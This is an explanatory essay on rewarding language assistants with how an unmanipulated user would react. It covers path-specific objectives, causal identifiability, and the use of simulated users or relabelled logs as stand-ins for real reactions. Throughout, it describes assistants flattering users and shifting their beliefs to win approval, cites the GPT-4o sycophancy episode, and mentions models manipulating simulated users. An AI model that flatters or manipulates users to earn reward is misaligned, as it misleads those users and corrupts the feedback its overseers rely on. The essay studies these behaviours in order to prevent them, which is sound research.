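# Estimating How an Unmanipulated User Would React: Simulated Users, Fresh Raters and Relabelled Conversations

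## Rewarding a reply by how an unmanipulated user would react

Developers train language models to be helpful assistants, such as ChatGPT, partly by using signs of users' approval, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a grateful message. An assistant can earn this approval by giving good answers, but also by changing users so that they approve more readily. Some researchers have therefore proposed rewarding each reply by the *counterfactual reaction*, which is how the user would have reacted to the same reply if the assistant had not first influenced their beliefs and preferences.

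Once an assistant has flattered a user, nobody can observe how that user would have reacted to its next reply without the flattery. Anyone who wants to train on this counterfactual reaction needs a *stand-in*, a practical substitute that yields a number. The candidates are language models that play the user, raters who see a reply without the conversation before it, and logged conversations that a developer rewrites and relabels. To judge them, one first has to know exactly what quantity they replace.

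### How approval becomes a reward

Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to give responses that earn approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the developer rates them using a set of reward signals, which can measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The developer then updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

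Most users never click anything, so a developer needs a way to use the few reactions it gets to predict how users would react to the other replies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the heart that users of its chatbot can leave on a reply. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The team trained a second model, a *reward model*, on a million logged replies to predict the probability that a reply would get a heart, given the reply, the user's latest message and up to ten earlier turns. They then trained assistants on a mixture of this prediction and scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than a version with no weight on them. It also wrote "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, compared with 0.72% for the other version, because users tend to leave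 hearts as a conversation ends.

Rewards can be based on reactions other than clicks. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model reads the user's reaction to an attempt and scores the attempt 100 if it was exactly right, 80 if it was acceptable, 20 if it needs adjusting and 0 if it was wrong. It gives no score if the reaction is unclear.

How hard such rewards push a model has a simple mathematical form. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work with the standard set-up, in which training maximises reward but charges the model for straying from its earlier self. The best the model can then do is

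π\*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here x is the conversation so far and y is a possible response. π_base(y | x) is the probability that the original model would give that response, π\*(y | x) is its probability after training, r(x, y) is its reward, and β sets how strongly the reward changes the probabilities. ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. If one response's reward is d higher than another's, training multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by exp(β · d).

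Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with exp(β · r), where r is the reward, across the original model's responses. The reason for the high reward doesn't matter, so if users approve more after flattery, training increases flattery even if no one intends it.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a further reward signal. The new model was noticeably *sycophantic*: it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The few users who tried it before launch had seemed to like it, but OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI blames several changes that together weakened its main reward signal, and says user feedback likely amplified the shift, so the case does not clearly show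 what rewarding approval does on its own. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI described a fault closer to the problem discussed here. It had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### An invented example

Suppose a user brings a business plan to an assistant. (The example and all its numbers are invented.) The assistant's opening turn either flatters the user or is neutral. The user then asks a question whose answer they cannot easily check. The assistant gives a good or a bad reply and is rewarded only if the user clicks thumbs-up.

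By the time the reply arrives, the user is either sceptical or deferential. Flattery makes the user deferential with probability 0.7, a neutral opening with probability 0.1. Sceptical users approve 80% of good replies and 20% of bad ones. Deferential users approve 95% of good replies and 85% of bad ones. A bad reply therefore earns, on average:

- after flattery, 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.655
- after a neutral opening, 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.265

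The same calculation for a good reply gives a reward of 0.905 after flattery and 0.815 after a neutral opening. Flattery therefore raises the reward for both good and bad replies, but by much more when the reply is bad (0.39) than when it is good (0.09). It also weakens the incentive to answer well, because a good reply's advantage over a bad one falls from 0.55 after a neutral opening to 0.25 after flattery.

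If an assistant can give only bad replies and flatters half the time before training, then with these numbers and β = 4, the formula above multiplies its odds of flattery by exp(4 × 0.39), or about 4.8. After training, it flatters 83% of the time.

The calculation is an average over states of mind. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use the same kind of average to study whether paid raters under sustained strain may start to prefer different replies. They show that if strain shifts judgments in a common direction, collecting more labels does not remove the bias. The effect of strain is still a hypothesis, and they present a plan for an audit but no data yet. Flattery adds a complication because the assistant being trained itself determines the mix of states.

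In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives, over eight rounds, with a model that either endorsed their actions or did not. People who talked to the endorsing model afterwards judged themselves more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Across this and two experiments with written scenarios, participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also reported more trust in the adviser and were more willing to come back.

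The experiments showed both parts of the example, a changed user and a higher rating, but not whether the change caused the rating. People may give higher ratings simply because they enjoy hearing that they were right, even if their beliefs haven't changed.

A newer study, Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), gives some reason for caution. It assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of an assistant. Across this and a companion writing study, participants found the version told to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, though the accurate one left people less confident more often than the ordinary model did. The two deliberately sycophantic versions did not get better ratings than the ordinary model, which already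 agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. Approval can evidently change without a detectable change in opinion, at least over a few minutes of chat. The 0.7 in the example is an assumption, and real shifts may be much smaller, though some assistants have learned to manipulate simulated users in training.

### Delicate state and the path-specific objective

One response would be to subtract reward for making users deferential. That requires someone to specify how deferential users ought to be, and what they ought to believe and want. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid having to specify this. They call a part of the world *delicate* when it is hard to specify a reward for and when deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Their example is a person's political beliefs. There may be no ethical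 ranking of such beliefs, or we may not trust a system's designers to write one down. In a conversation with an assistant, the delicate state is the user's beliefs, preferences and trust. Designers can still reward the rest of the state, such as whether a piece of code runs, in the ordinary way.

Farquhar and colleagues propose letting the assistant affect the delicate state but not rewarding it for doing so. The idea comes from causal diagrams, in which nodes represent variables and arrows represent causal influences. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, showed how to use such a diagram to identify an agent's incentives. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues use, an agent can have a reason to control a variable as a means only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that variable, to its reward. The flattery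 example contains the chain opening turn → deference → thumbs-up. A *path-specific objective* cuts this chain at its first arrow when calculating reward, so that it counts only the effects of an action that do not run through the delicate state.

Farquhar and colleagues show that, for a single action, this comes down to calculating

U(π, Z under ā, a)

The symbols mean the following.

- **a** is the action under evaluation, here the flattering opening.
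- **ā** (read "a-bar") is a default action to compare it with, here the neutral opening.
- **Z** is the delicate state at every later point in the conversation. "Z under ā" is the course that the user's beliefs, preferences and trust would have taken if the assistant had done ā.
- **π** is the policy, the rule by which the assistant will choose its later turns.
- **U** is the total reward that results when the assistant does a and then follows π, while the user's delicate state runs as it would have run under ā.

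The full notation also includes ε, which represents everything determined by chance. The calculation holds ε fixed, so it applies to this particular user rather than an average one. A user who would have stayed sceptical after a neutral opening counts as sceptical, even if flattery actually won them over. Strictly, the objective is U minus the expected reward under the default action, but that reward is the same for every action compared, so subtracting it doesn't change which one is chosen.

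In the business plan example, let a be flattery, ā the neutral opening, and π a policy that goes on to give a bad reply. The user whose approval enters the sum is deferential with probability 0.1, because that is what the neutral opening would have produced. The bad reply therefore earns 0.265 after either opening, so flattery adds no reward. A good reply still earns 0.815, which preserves its full advantage of 0.55.

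Farquhar and colleagues apply the calculation to one decision at a time, starting from the user's state at that point. The counterfactual reaction instead takes the user's beliefs and preferences from the *baseline conversation*, the one that would have happened if the assistant had followed its default behaviour throughout, so the unflattered user judges later replies too. Causal theory faces harder questions about which default to choose and whether any data could reveal Z under ā.

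What goes into Z, the delicate state, matters as much. In a simulated recommendation system, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but let the system influence their loyalty, reasoning that a service may earn loyalty by being good. An assistant's designer could say the same about trust. But if the designer leaves trust out of Z in the flattery example, and flattery works by raising trust, the whole 0.39 comes back. The objective also rewards effects that bypass Z. If users clicked thumbs-up on the flattery itself because a compliment is pleasant to read, those clicks would still count. This is why it matters that Cheng and colleagues could not separate the pleasure of agreement from a change in the rater.

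A small grid-world in the same paper shows what kind of agent this training produces. The agent earns 10 for reaching an ice cream by a short path and 1 by a long one, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and collects 10. When training calculates the reward as though the person were still on the path, the agent takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short one. Likewise, an assistant with a path-specific objective could respond to a user's change of mind but would have no reason to cause it.

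A system with no incentive to influence a user can still do so. Safety therefore also requires what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, meaning that side effects on the delicate state are unlikely to do harm. Their recommendation system does not meet this condition. The simulated users grow more interested in whatever it shows them, so their tastes drift even under random recommendations. The path-specific objective slowed the drift but did not stop it.

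The objective also stops rewarding good influence. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, trained agents on it in two toy games. In one, a weak player can scare off an attacker by pretending to be strong, and the agent learned to play honestly. In the other, a player can earn points only by telling a partner something, whether true or false. Because training removed the link between the message and the partner's decision, the agent learned nothing. Likewise, an assistant that taught the user in its first turn how to spot a bad business plan would get no credit for the user's better judgment.

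The counterfactual reaction reflects every mistaken belief the user would still have held at that point in the baseline conversation, so an uninfluenced user is not the same as a better-informed one. A judge who has looked up the right answer may reject a reply that the uninfluenced user would have approved. That verdict may be useful, but it does not estimate the uninfluenced user's reaction.

### What each stand-in does

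In the example, we know the right reward for a bad reply is 0.265 because we invented the users. A developer has only the log, which shows a flattering opening, a bad reply and, probably, a thumbs-up.

A *simulated user* is a language model prompted or trained to write or judge as a user would. Here the developer describes the person with the business plan, has the model play that person through a neutral opening, shows it the bad reply and records whether it approves. Over many runs, a perfect simulated user would approve 26.5% of the time.

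A *fresh rater* is a person or model that judges the reply without having seen the earlier conversation, so the flattery there cannot make the rater deferential. But the rater is not the user and has no stake in the plan. If every fresh rater were sceptical, bad replies would earn 0.20 and good ones 0.80. These are close to the correct rewards but not equal to them, because one user in ten would have been deferential even after a neutral opening.

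With a *relabelled history*, the developer keeps the logged conversation in the training data but replaces the flattering opening with a neutral turn, the thumbs-up with a new label, or both. If the new labels are right, 26.5% of such bad replies are marked as approved. If the developer replaces only the opening and keeps the old thumbs-up, the bad reply still receives a reward of 0.655, and the conversation no longer shows the flattery.

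### Level error, effect error and leakage

A stand-in's numbers will not match the counterfactual reaction exactly, and some mismatches matter much less than others.

A *level error* makes a stand-in's reactions too favourable or too harsh by the same amount everywhere. Adding 0.1 to every number gives the bad reply a reward of 0.365 after either opening and the good reply 0.915, so the rankings stay the same. The trained assistant doesn't change either, because in the formula from Shapira and colleagues, adding a constant to every reward multiplies every option's weight by the same factor, which the rescaling removes.

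The error is harmless only if it is the same everywhere. If a stand-in scores replies 0.1 too high only after flattery, this doesn't affect the choice between a good and a bad reply at that point, because both get the extra 0.1. But it distorts the choice of opening, because flattery raises the score of every reply that follows.

Level errors also matter when a developer mixes two sources of reward. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes a case in which a live user scores one attempt at a task and a frozen copy of the model scores further attempts. The two sets of scores differ by a systematic offset. The method compares each attempt with the average of its group, and leaves the user's score out of that average so that the offset cannot shift it.

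An *effect error* occurs when a change in the assistant's behaviour changes the stand-in's reactions too much, too little or in the wrong direction. For example, a simulated user that is too polite might approve 70% of good replies and 50% of bad ones, a gap of 0.20 where the correct gap is 0.55. It still ranks the replies correctly, but it trains the assistant less strongly to give good ones. If β is 4 and the assistant starts out giving good and bad replies equally often, training with the correct gap would raise its share of good replies to 90%, while training with the polite simulated user would raise it only to 69%. A stand-in that preferred bad replies would train the assistant to give them.

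*Leakage* occurs when influence from the real conversation reaches the stand-in, so that manipulation still earns a reward. Suppose flattery has half its usual effect on the stand-in. The bad reply then earns 0.46 after flattery, midway between 0.265 and 0.655, and 0.265 after a neutral opening. Flattery therefore adds 0.195 to the reward, half of what it added under real approval. With the same β of 4, this is still enough to make the assistant that can give only bad replies flatter 69% of the time, up from half.

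| Source of the reward | Bad reply after flattery | Bad reply after neutral opening | Gain from flattery | Good minus bad after neutral opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real approval | 0.655 | 0.265 | 0.390 | 0.55 |
| Counterfactual reaction | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Level error (0.1 too generous) | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Effect error (too polite) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Leakage (half the real effect) | 0.460 | 0.265 | 0.195 | 0.55 |

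Leakage is also an effect error, since the stand-in's reaction changes with the opening turn and the counterfactual reaction does not. It has a separate name because it restores the incentive that this kind of reward was meant to remove, and because a developer can easily miss it. For example, testing the stand-in in the last row on conversations with neutral openings would reveal no error. Avoiding leakage is not enough, because a stand-in that returned 0.5 for every reply would have no leakage but would teach the assistant nothing.

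## What causal theory requires of an estimate

To measure the error, a developer needs to compare the stand-in with some true values of the counterfactual reaction. Experiments can supply some of these values, but no experiment, however large, can supply the others.

### One reply, two conversations

In the business plan example, the assistant answers a message from the flattered user. The counterfactual reaction is how a user who heard a neutral opening instead would react to that answer. The answer comes from the actual conversation and the user judging it comes from the baseline conversation, so no single course of events contains both.

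Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, call such a quantity a *cross-world counterfactual*. In the notation used so far, it is Y(a, Z(ā)), the reaction Y if the assistant does a while the user's delicate state Z is whatever it would have been under the default ā. To observe it for one person, a researcher would have to apply ā, record Z, then start again with a and hold Z at the recorded value. This is possible only in the rare cases where the first treatment does not interfere with the second, and a user who has read a compliment cannot unread it before the second treatment.

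The *controlled direct effect* looks much like the *natural direct effect* but is easier to estimate. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin that also affects recovery. The controlled direct effect compares patients with and without the drug while everyone takes the same fixed dose of aspirin. The natural direct effect instead keeps each patient at the dose they would have taken without the drug. If a patient takes aspirin only when given the drug, and the drug works only with aspirin, the natural effect is zero but the controlled effect at a normal dose of aspirin is not.

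The controlled version for an assistant would put every user in the same state. If all of them were sceptical, 20% would approve the bad reply. The natural version keeps the one user in ten who would have been deferential anyway, which gives 26.5%. The counterfactual reaction is the natural version. Researchers can measure a controlled effect by randomising both the drug and the aspirin. They can't measure the natural effect this way, because once they give a patient the drug, they can no longer learn how much aspirin that patient would have taken without it.

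### The recanting witness

Pearl generalised the natural effect to any choice of paths. The analyst draws the causal diagram, marks the arrows that should count, and recalculates every variable. Marked arrows carry the value the cause takes under the new action, and unmarked arrows carry the value it would have had under the default. The resulting change in the outcome is the *path-specific effect*, which is the basis of the path-specific objective. Pearl noted that some of these effects are not *identifiable*, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer, but did not settle which ones are identifiable.

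Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, settled the question. No set of experiments on the variables in the diagram can recover the effect of X on Y if some variable R in between meets these conditions:

- an allowed path leads from X to R
- an allowed path leads from R to Y
- a forbidden path also leads from R to Y.

They call R a *recanting witness*, because it has to behave as if X had one value along the first route to Y and a different value along the second. If there is no such variable, and no hidden common causes, experiments are enough. (Farquhar and colleagues restate the theorem with a stray "no" that reverses it, but they apply it correctly.)

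Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug. In their diagram, it can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. A researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took the same antibiotics they would have taken without it. The researcher cannot learn this from experiments, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. Experiments would be enough to answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

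In a conversation with an assistant, the user's next message is a recanting witness. The assistant's opening question influences what the user writes. The message supplies facts that improve the next reply, and a designer wants to reward the assistant for drawing them out. But writing the message can also change the user's beliefs and so affect how they judge the reply. For example, someone who has just added up their costs may trust their plan less. Farquhar and colleagues find the same structure in their general diagram, where the ordinary part of the world after one step influences the delicate part later. They conclude that experiments cannot identify these effects beyond a single time step.

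Some invented numbers show what goes wrong. An assistant can open by asking about costs (the action) or about customers (the default). After either question, half the users write out their figures. Those who do get a tailored reply and become cautious. The rest get a generic reply and stay relaxed. Approval depends on both:

| | Relaxed user | Cautious user |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored reply | 90% | 80% |
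| Generic reply | 70% | 20% |

The path-specific calculation gives each user the reply they would get after the costs question and the degree of caution they would have after the customers question. If the same people would write out their figures after either question, half are cautious users with a tailored reply and half are relaxed users with a generic one, so average approval is 75%. If instead one half of the population would write out figures only after the costs question, and the other half only after the customers question, half are relaxed users with a tailored reply and half are cautious users with a generic one, so the average is 55%.

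Every experiment would have the same result in these two populations, because each user hears only one of the questions. Avin and colleagues prove their theorem with a pair of models that differ in this way. The two populations would give the same answer, though, if caution lowered approval by the same number of points for both replies. Avin and colleagues mention linear models as an exception where identification is still possible.

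### Assumptions about two worlds at once

Even when there is no recanting witness, the calculation needs an assumption that goes beyond ordinary experimental practice. Researchers usually compute a natural effect with what is known as the *mediation formula*:

average of Y(a, Z(ā)) = Σ_z E[Y | a, z] · P(z | ā)

For each state z, the formula takes the average reaction of users in that state after a and weights it by how common the state is after ā. This calculation gave 0.265 in the flattery example.

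The multiplication is valid only if Y(a, z) is independent of Z(ā). That is, the state a user would have been in after a neutral opening must carry no information about how that user would react after flattery with their state held at z. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, point out that this assumption can fail without any experiment on these variables showing it, because we never observe both quantities for the same user.

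Robins and colleagues show how this could happen with a hypothetical study of ivermectin, a drug against river blindness. Some people join a trial that assigns the drug at random, while others can buy it in local shops. Only the trial offers a clinic that treats a harmful side effect. People who are inclined to take medicines are more likely to buy the drug outside the trial and to accept the clinic's treatment inside it.

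The drug's effect is unconfounded within each group. Inside the trial, chance decides who gets the drug. Outside it there is no clinic, so the inclination affects eyesight only through the drug. But the mediation formula gives a wrong answer for how people would fare if they chose the drug for themselves and also had the clinic, because the inclination would then influence both the choice and the outcome. An experiment that randomised both group and drug would not have revealed this problem.

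An assistant could create the same pattern. Suppose that after a neutral opening, users who habitually check sources are less likely than others to become deferential. The flattering opening makes both groups equally likely to become deferential, but it includes links that only the checkers follow, and what they read changes their verdict on the next reply. Each opening taken alone would show no confounding.

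Without the independence assumption, the answer can only be narrowed to a range. Robins and colleagues give bounds for the case where the state and the outcome are both binary. In the flattery example, these put counterfactual approval between 10% and 30% for the bad reply and between 75% and 90% for the good one. Flattered users approve the bad reply 65.5% of the time, which is well above the upper bound, so a researcher would detect the inflation even without the assumption. To use these bounds, the researcher must still observe whether each user is deferential and rule out ordinary confounding.

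A simulator avoids these difficulties. The programmer wrote the rules by which users change, so a computer can run the default conversation, save the user's state, replay the actual conversation with the same random draws, and insert the saved state. Farquhar and colleagues note that one can assume the required independence in simulated environments. The quantity is then computable, but it describes only the program. In one simulator, both questions could elicit figures from the same people, while in another they could elicit them from opposite halves. Both simulators would match every experiment on real users, but the first would return 75% and the second 55%. So a simulated user can correctly predict real reactions after every opening and still give the wrong counterfactual reaction.

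Some of these questions can be turned into ordinary experiments. Robins and Richardson discuss Pearl's example of nicotine-free cigarettes. Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the rest of the cigarette causes them only by other routes. Then the heart attack rate of smokers who somehow had the blood pressure of non-smokers equals the rate among people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes, which a trial can measure once such cigarettes exist.

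A developer can make the equivalent of a nicotine-free cigarette by deleting the compliment from an opening and leaving the information. This answers the two-world question if the compliment affects approval only through the user's delicate state and the information does not affect that state. But the information often will affect it. For example, "your rent alone exceeds your expected sales" is useful and also changes what the user believes, and no editing can separate the two. Robins and Richardson show what happens when both components affect the same intermediate variable. In a conversation, the user would write a message that they would not have written after either the full flattering opening or the default. The edited opening is still worth testing, but the result is no longer the path-specific effect.

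### What a randomised test can measure

The problem becomes much easier if researchers write the reply in advance, so that it is the same whatever the user says. If the opening affects approval only through the user's delicate state, the average counterfactual reaction is the average approval among users who heard the neutral opening and then received that reply.

Researchers could therefore recruit people with a real task, such as judging a business plan, and randomly assign each person a flattering or neutral opening. They would then give everyone the same prepared reply, or one of two if they also want to vary its quality, and record who approves.

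The researchers then give a stand-in the flattering conversation and ask it to estimate the uninfluenced reaction. They compare its average estimate with the average reaction of the groups that heard the neutral opening. They can repeat this with the neutral conversation. The stand-in has a level error if its estimates are too high by the same amount both times, and leakage if they are too high only after flattery.

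This test gives an average, whereas the path-specific objective concerns a particular user. An approval rate of 26.5% could mean that about a quarter of users always approve, or that every user approves about a quarter of the time. Training mostly needs only averages, but they must be averages over users who look alike to the assistant when it replies. By then, users have revealed something about themselves in messages written after flattery. Those who respond to a compliment with "I'm resigning tomorrow" are probably not typical, and researchers cannot identify their counterparts in the group that heard the neutral opening.

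Measuring users' traits before the first turn would help. Pearl proves that experiments can identify the average natural effect if these traits fully explain the connection between the state users would have been in and how they would react. Prior trust in the assistant and knowledge of the subject are obvious traits to measure, but a researcher could never be sure of having measured every relevant one.

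Longer conversations are harder because users write different messages after different openings. Researchers must either script the middle of the conversation, which removes much of what they wanted to study, or let it vary, which makes every new message another recanting witness. The prepared reply may also stop making sense. If it answers a question about rent that the user never asked, a low rating may reflect only confusion. Researchers can restrict the test to replies that fit after either opening, but those replies depend least on the conversation, so a stand-in that does well on them may do worse on others.

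### Three baselines

All of this takes the default ā as given. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in the user's state under it.

With a *policy baseline*, the designer picks a trustworthy default policy and works out how the user would have developed under it. They consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. A *state baseline* instead assumes a rule for how users naturally change. The simplest is a *fixed state*, which assumes the user stays as they were at the start. This is reasonable if little would have changed anyway.

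Each stand-in implies one of these baselines, even if its designer didn't choose it. The table uses the flattery example and supposes that everyone starts out sceptical and that the assumed rule makes 5% of users deferential.

| Baseline | Deferential users | Reward for bad reply | Closest stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy | 10% | 0.265 | Simulated user taken through a neutral opening, or relabelled history with a neutral opening and a new label |
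| Assumed natural change | 5% | 0.2325 | Simulated user, or model that writes new labels, told how users usually change |
| Frozen initial state | 0% | 0.200 | Simulated user given only a description from before the conversation, or a fresh rater |

A fresh rater fits the last row only loosely, because the rater is not the user. The three rewards differ slightly, but none depends on the opening the assistant actually used, so none rewards flattery.

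Farquhar and colleagues read several older proposals in these terms. In *decoupled approval*, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, the reward comes from evaluating a different action from the one the agent took. This amounts to a policy baseline whose default is a fresh sample from the agent's own current policy. Suppose an assistant flatters half the time. The judge is then deferential with probability 0.4, and a bad reply gets a reward of 0.46 whether or not the assistant opens with flattery. Flattery therefore adds nothing to the reward, but the judge is still lenient, and becomes more lenient if the assistant starts to flatter more for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that the usual guarantees that training will converge require a baseline that does not depend on the current policy.

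*Counterfactual reward* scores an agent with the reward function that would have resulted from a default policy, so it too is a policy baseline. Its designers intended it for agents that tamper with their own reward function, and they assumed that this function does not directly affect the rest of the world. Users' beliefs do affect the rest of the world, because they shape what users write next. A *frozen preference model*, trained once on a person's preferences and then left unchanged, is a fixed state.

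Whatever the baseline, Farquhar and colleagues require that the estimate of the user's state not depend on anything the assistant's action causes, even indirectly. Otherwise the assistant can influence the estimate and again has an incentive to manipulate the user.

This condition is hard to meet with logged conversations because everything the user wrote after the flattery is partly an effect of it. A simulated user given the message "You're right, I'm resigning tomorrow" will probably be deferential, but without that message, the simulation may lack the context for the reply. A developer who infers the user's initial beliefs from the complete log also violates the condition, a form of look-ahead bias.

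Leakage can also occur when the developer has and uses the user's baseline state. Suppose deferential users in the logs always write deferential messages. A reward model trained on these logs could predict approval equally well from the user's state or from the message, since the two always match. If it relies on the message, substituting the baseline state changes nothing, and the model rewards flattery as much as before. To prevent this, a developer would need data in which the state and the message differ, such as data from sceptical users who were asked to send a deferential message.

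### The recommendation experiment

Farquhar and colleagues compared the three baselines in the simulated recommendation system mentioned earlier, which has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A small neural network chooses an article for each visitor and earns a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and every user becomes slightly more interested in the kind of article they saw. Twenty such systems run in parallel for 2,000 steps. Every ten steps, copies of the best performers replace the worst, which favours systems that make their users' tastes more predictable.

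The path-specific objective changes how this selection scores the systems. Under the fixed state, it scores a system as though users still had their original tastes. Under the policy baseline, it uses the tastes users would have developed if they had been given random recommendations. Under the state baseline, it scores a system as though each user came to like their favourite type a little more at every step.

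Over 100 random seeds, all three reduced the drift in users' tastes by similar amounts, with the policy baseline reducing it slightly more. None lost meaningful accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. Loyalty changed as fast as before, as intended. An older method, which moves the systems to a new set of users at every step, looked better at first but ended with more drift, because it also made the systems more accurate.

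The experiment shows that removing the incentive has a measurable effect when the estimate is right. It does not test whether anyone could get the estimate right for real people, because the programmers wrote the rule for how tastes change. The three baselines may have given similar results partly because tastes moved in tiny steps, so a frozen user and a user shown random articles would not have differed much. People who discuss a major decision with an assistant for weeks could change a lot under any default, and the choice of baseline would then matter more.

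The baselines remove only the incentive to influence users, so none of them can prevent the drift that even random recommendations cause. Safety therefore also depends on stability. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already think for themselves amid influences from many directions. But they also say that the articles that most interest a person, given their present views, might be the ones that radicalise them. A recommender designed only to interest people would then do harm without any incentive to change anyone's mind.

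One example of harmless-looking behaviour with bad results is enough to show that a system is unstable. Proving stability is an open problem, and probably a matter of degree. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues already gives some reason to doubt that assistants are stable. An assistant could get into the habit of endorsing what people did simply because people enjoy agreement, and this could still change how they judge themselves.

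### Who chooses the baseline

Someone must also decide which version of the user has the authority to judge. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant that follows her initial preferences refuses. It is unclear whether refusing respects Alice or overrides her.

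Treating the user's initial preferences as fixed can also cause harm. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who talks to a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences he had at the outset. If he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot learns to encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them. The researchers call this *reward lock-in*. A policy baseline would avoid it if Charlie would have changed his mind under the default policy, but the outcome then depends on which default the designer picked.

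Mathematics alone may not settle the choice. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want to if he had already been exposed to some. Here it seems obvious that the uninfluenced Bob should decide, but they point out that changing only the story, and none of the numbers, can make the influence look desirable. They also compare eight ways of defining what an assistant should optimise when preferences change. Each either permits influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that in many settings the assistant should do nothing.

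They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. In practice the developer decides whose preferences count, often without noticing, by writing the neutral opening or the description that a simulated user starts from. A developer can at least compute the reward under several defensible baselines and check whether the ranking of replies changes. The ranking does not change in the business plan example, because the good reply wins and flattery earns nothing extra under all three baselines. In Alice's case, whether she gets her fast food depends on the baseline.

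## How language models play the user, and when they change who the user is

A simulated user can take part in conversations that never happened, so it is the most direct way to put a baseline into practice. Its judgment of the real reply is useful only if the model behaves like a user and is still playing the same user at the end of the conversation.

### Building a simulated user

The cheapest way to simulate a user is to give an assistant model a *persona*, a short description of the person to play, such as an age, a sex and a goal. But developers have trained these models to be helpful, and they stay helpful when they play the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) compared prompted assistants with *UserLM-8b*, a small model they trained on real users' messages.

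They started with about 344,000 English conversations between ChatGPT and members of the public. GPT-4o read each complete conversation and wrote a general summary of what the user wanted. The team then trained a *base model* (one that has learned to predict text but has had no assistant training) to write each of the user's messages from this summary and the conversation so far. The model also learned to end the conversation where the real user had.

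| Test | Prompted GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in first messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Ending conversations where the real user did (F1, which penalises missed and false endings) | 1 | 64 | – |
| Detector's confidence that a human wrote the message | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Staying in the user's role | 39% | 94% | – |
| Keeping to the user's goal | 71% | 95% | – |

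To test whether the simulated user kept to its role, the researchers had it ask a multiple-choice question, and the assistant then asked it for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered 61% of the time, as if it were the assistant. To test whether it kept to its goal, the assistant suggested a different topic, and GPT-4o went along with it 29% of the time. A simulated user that gives way so easily would exaggerate how much an assistant can influence people. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better, but size alone did not help, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini kept to its role and goal more often.

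Naous and colleagues also had both simulators ask a GPT-4o assistant for help with maths and coding problems. The assistant scored 74.6% with GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8b. They take the lower score as a sign that UserLM-8b is more realistic, but no real users tried the same problems, and in 44% of its conversations UserLM-8b made demands that were not part of the task.

In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) also blames many reported failures on asking assistants to role-play. Kang prefers base models because they learned from text by an enormous variety of people. To make one play a particular person, Kang gives it a *backstory*, a first-person life story that a base model wrote in response to a prompt such as "Tell me about yourself".

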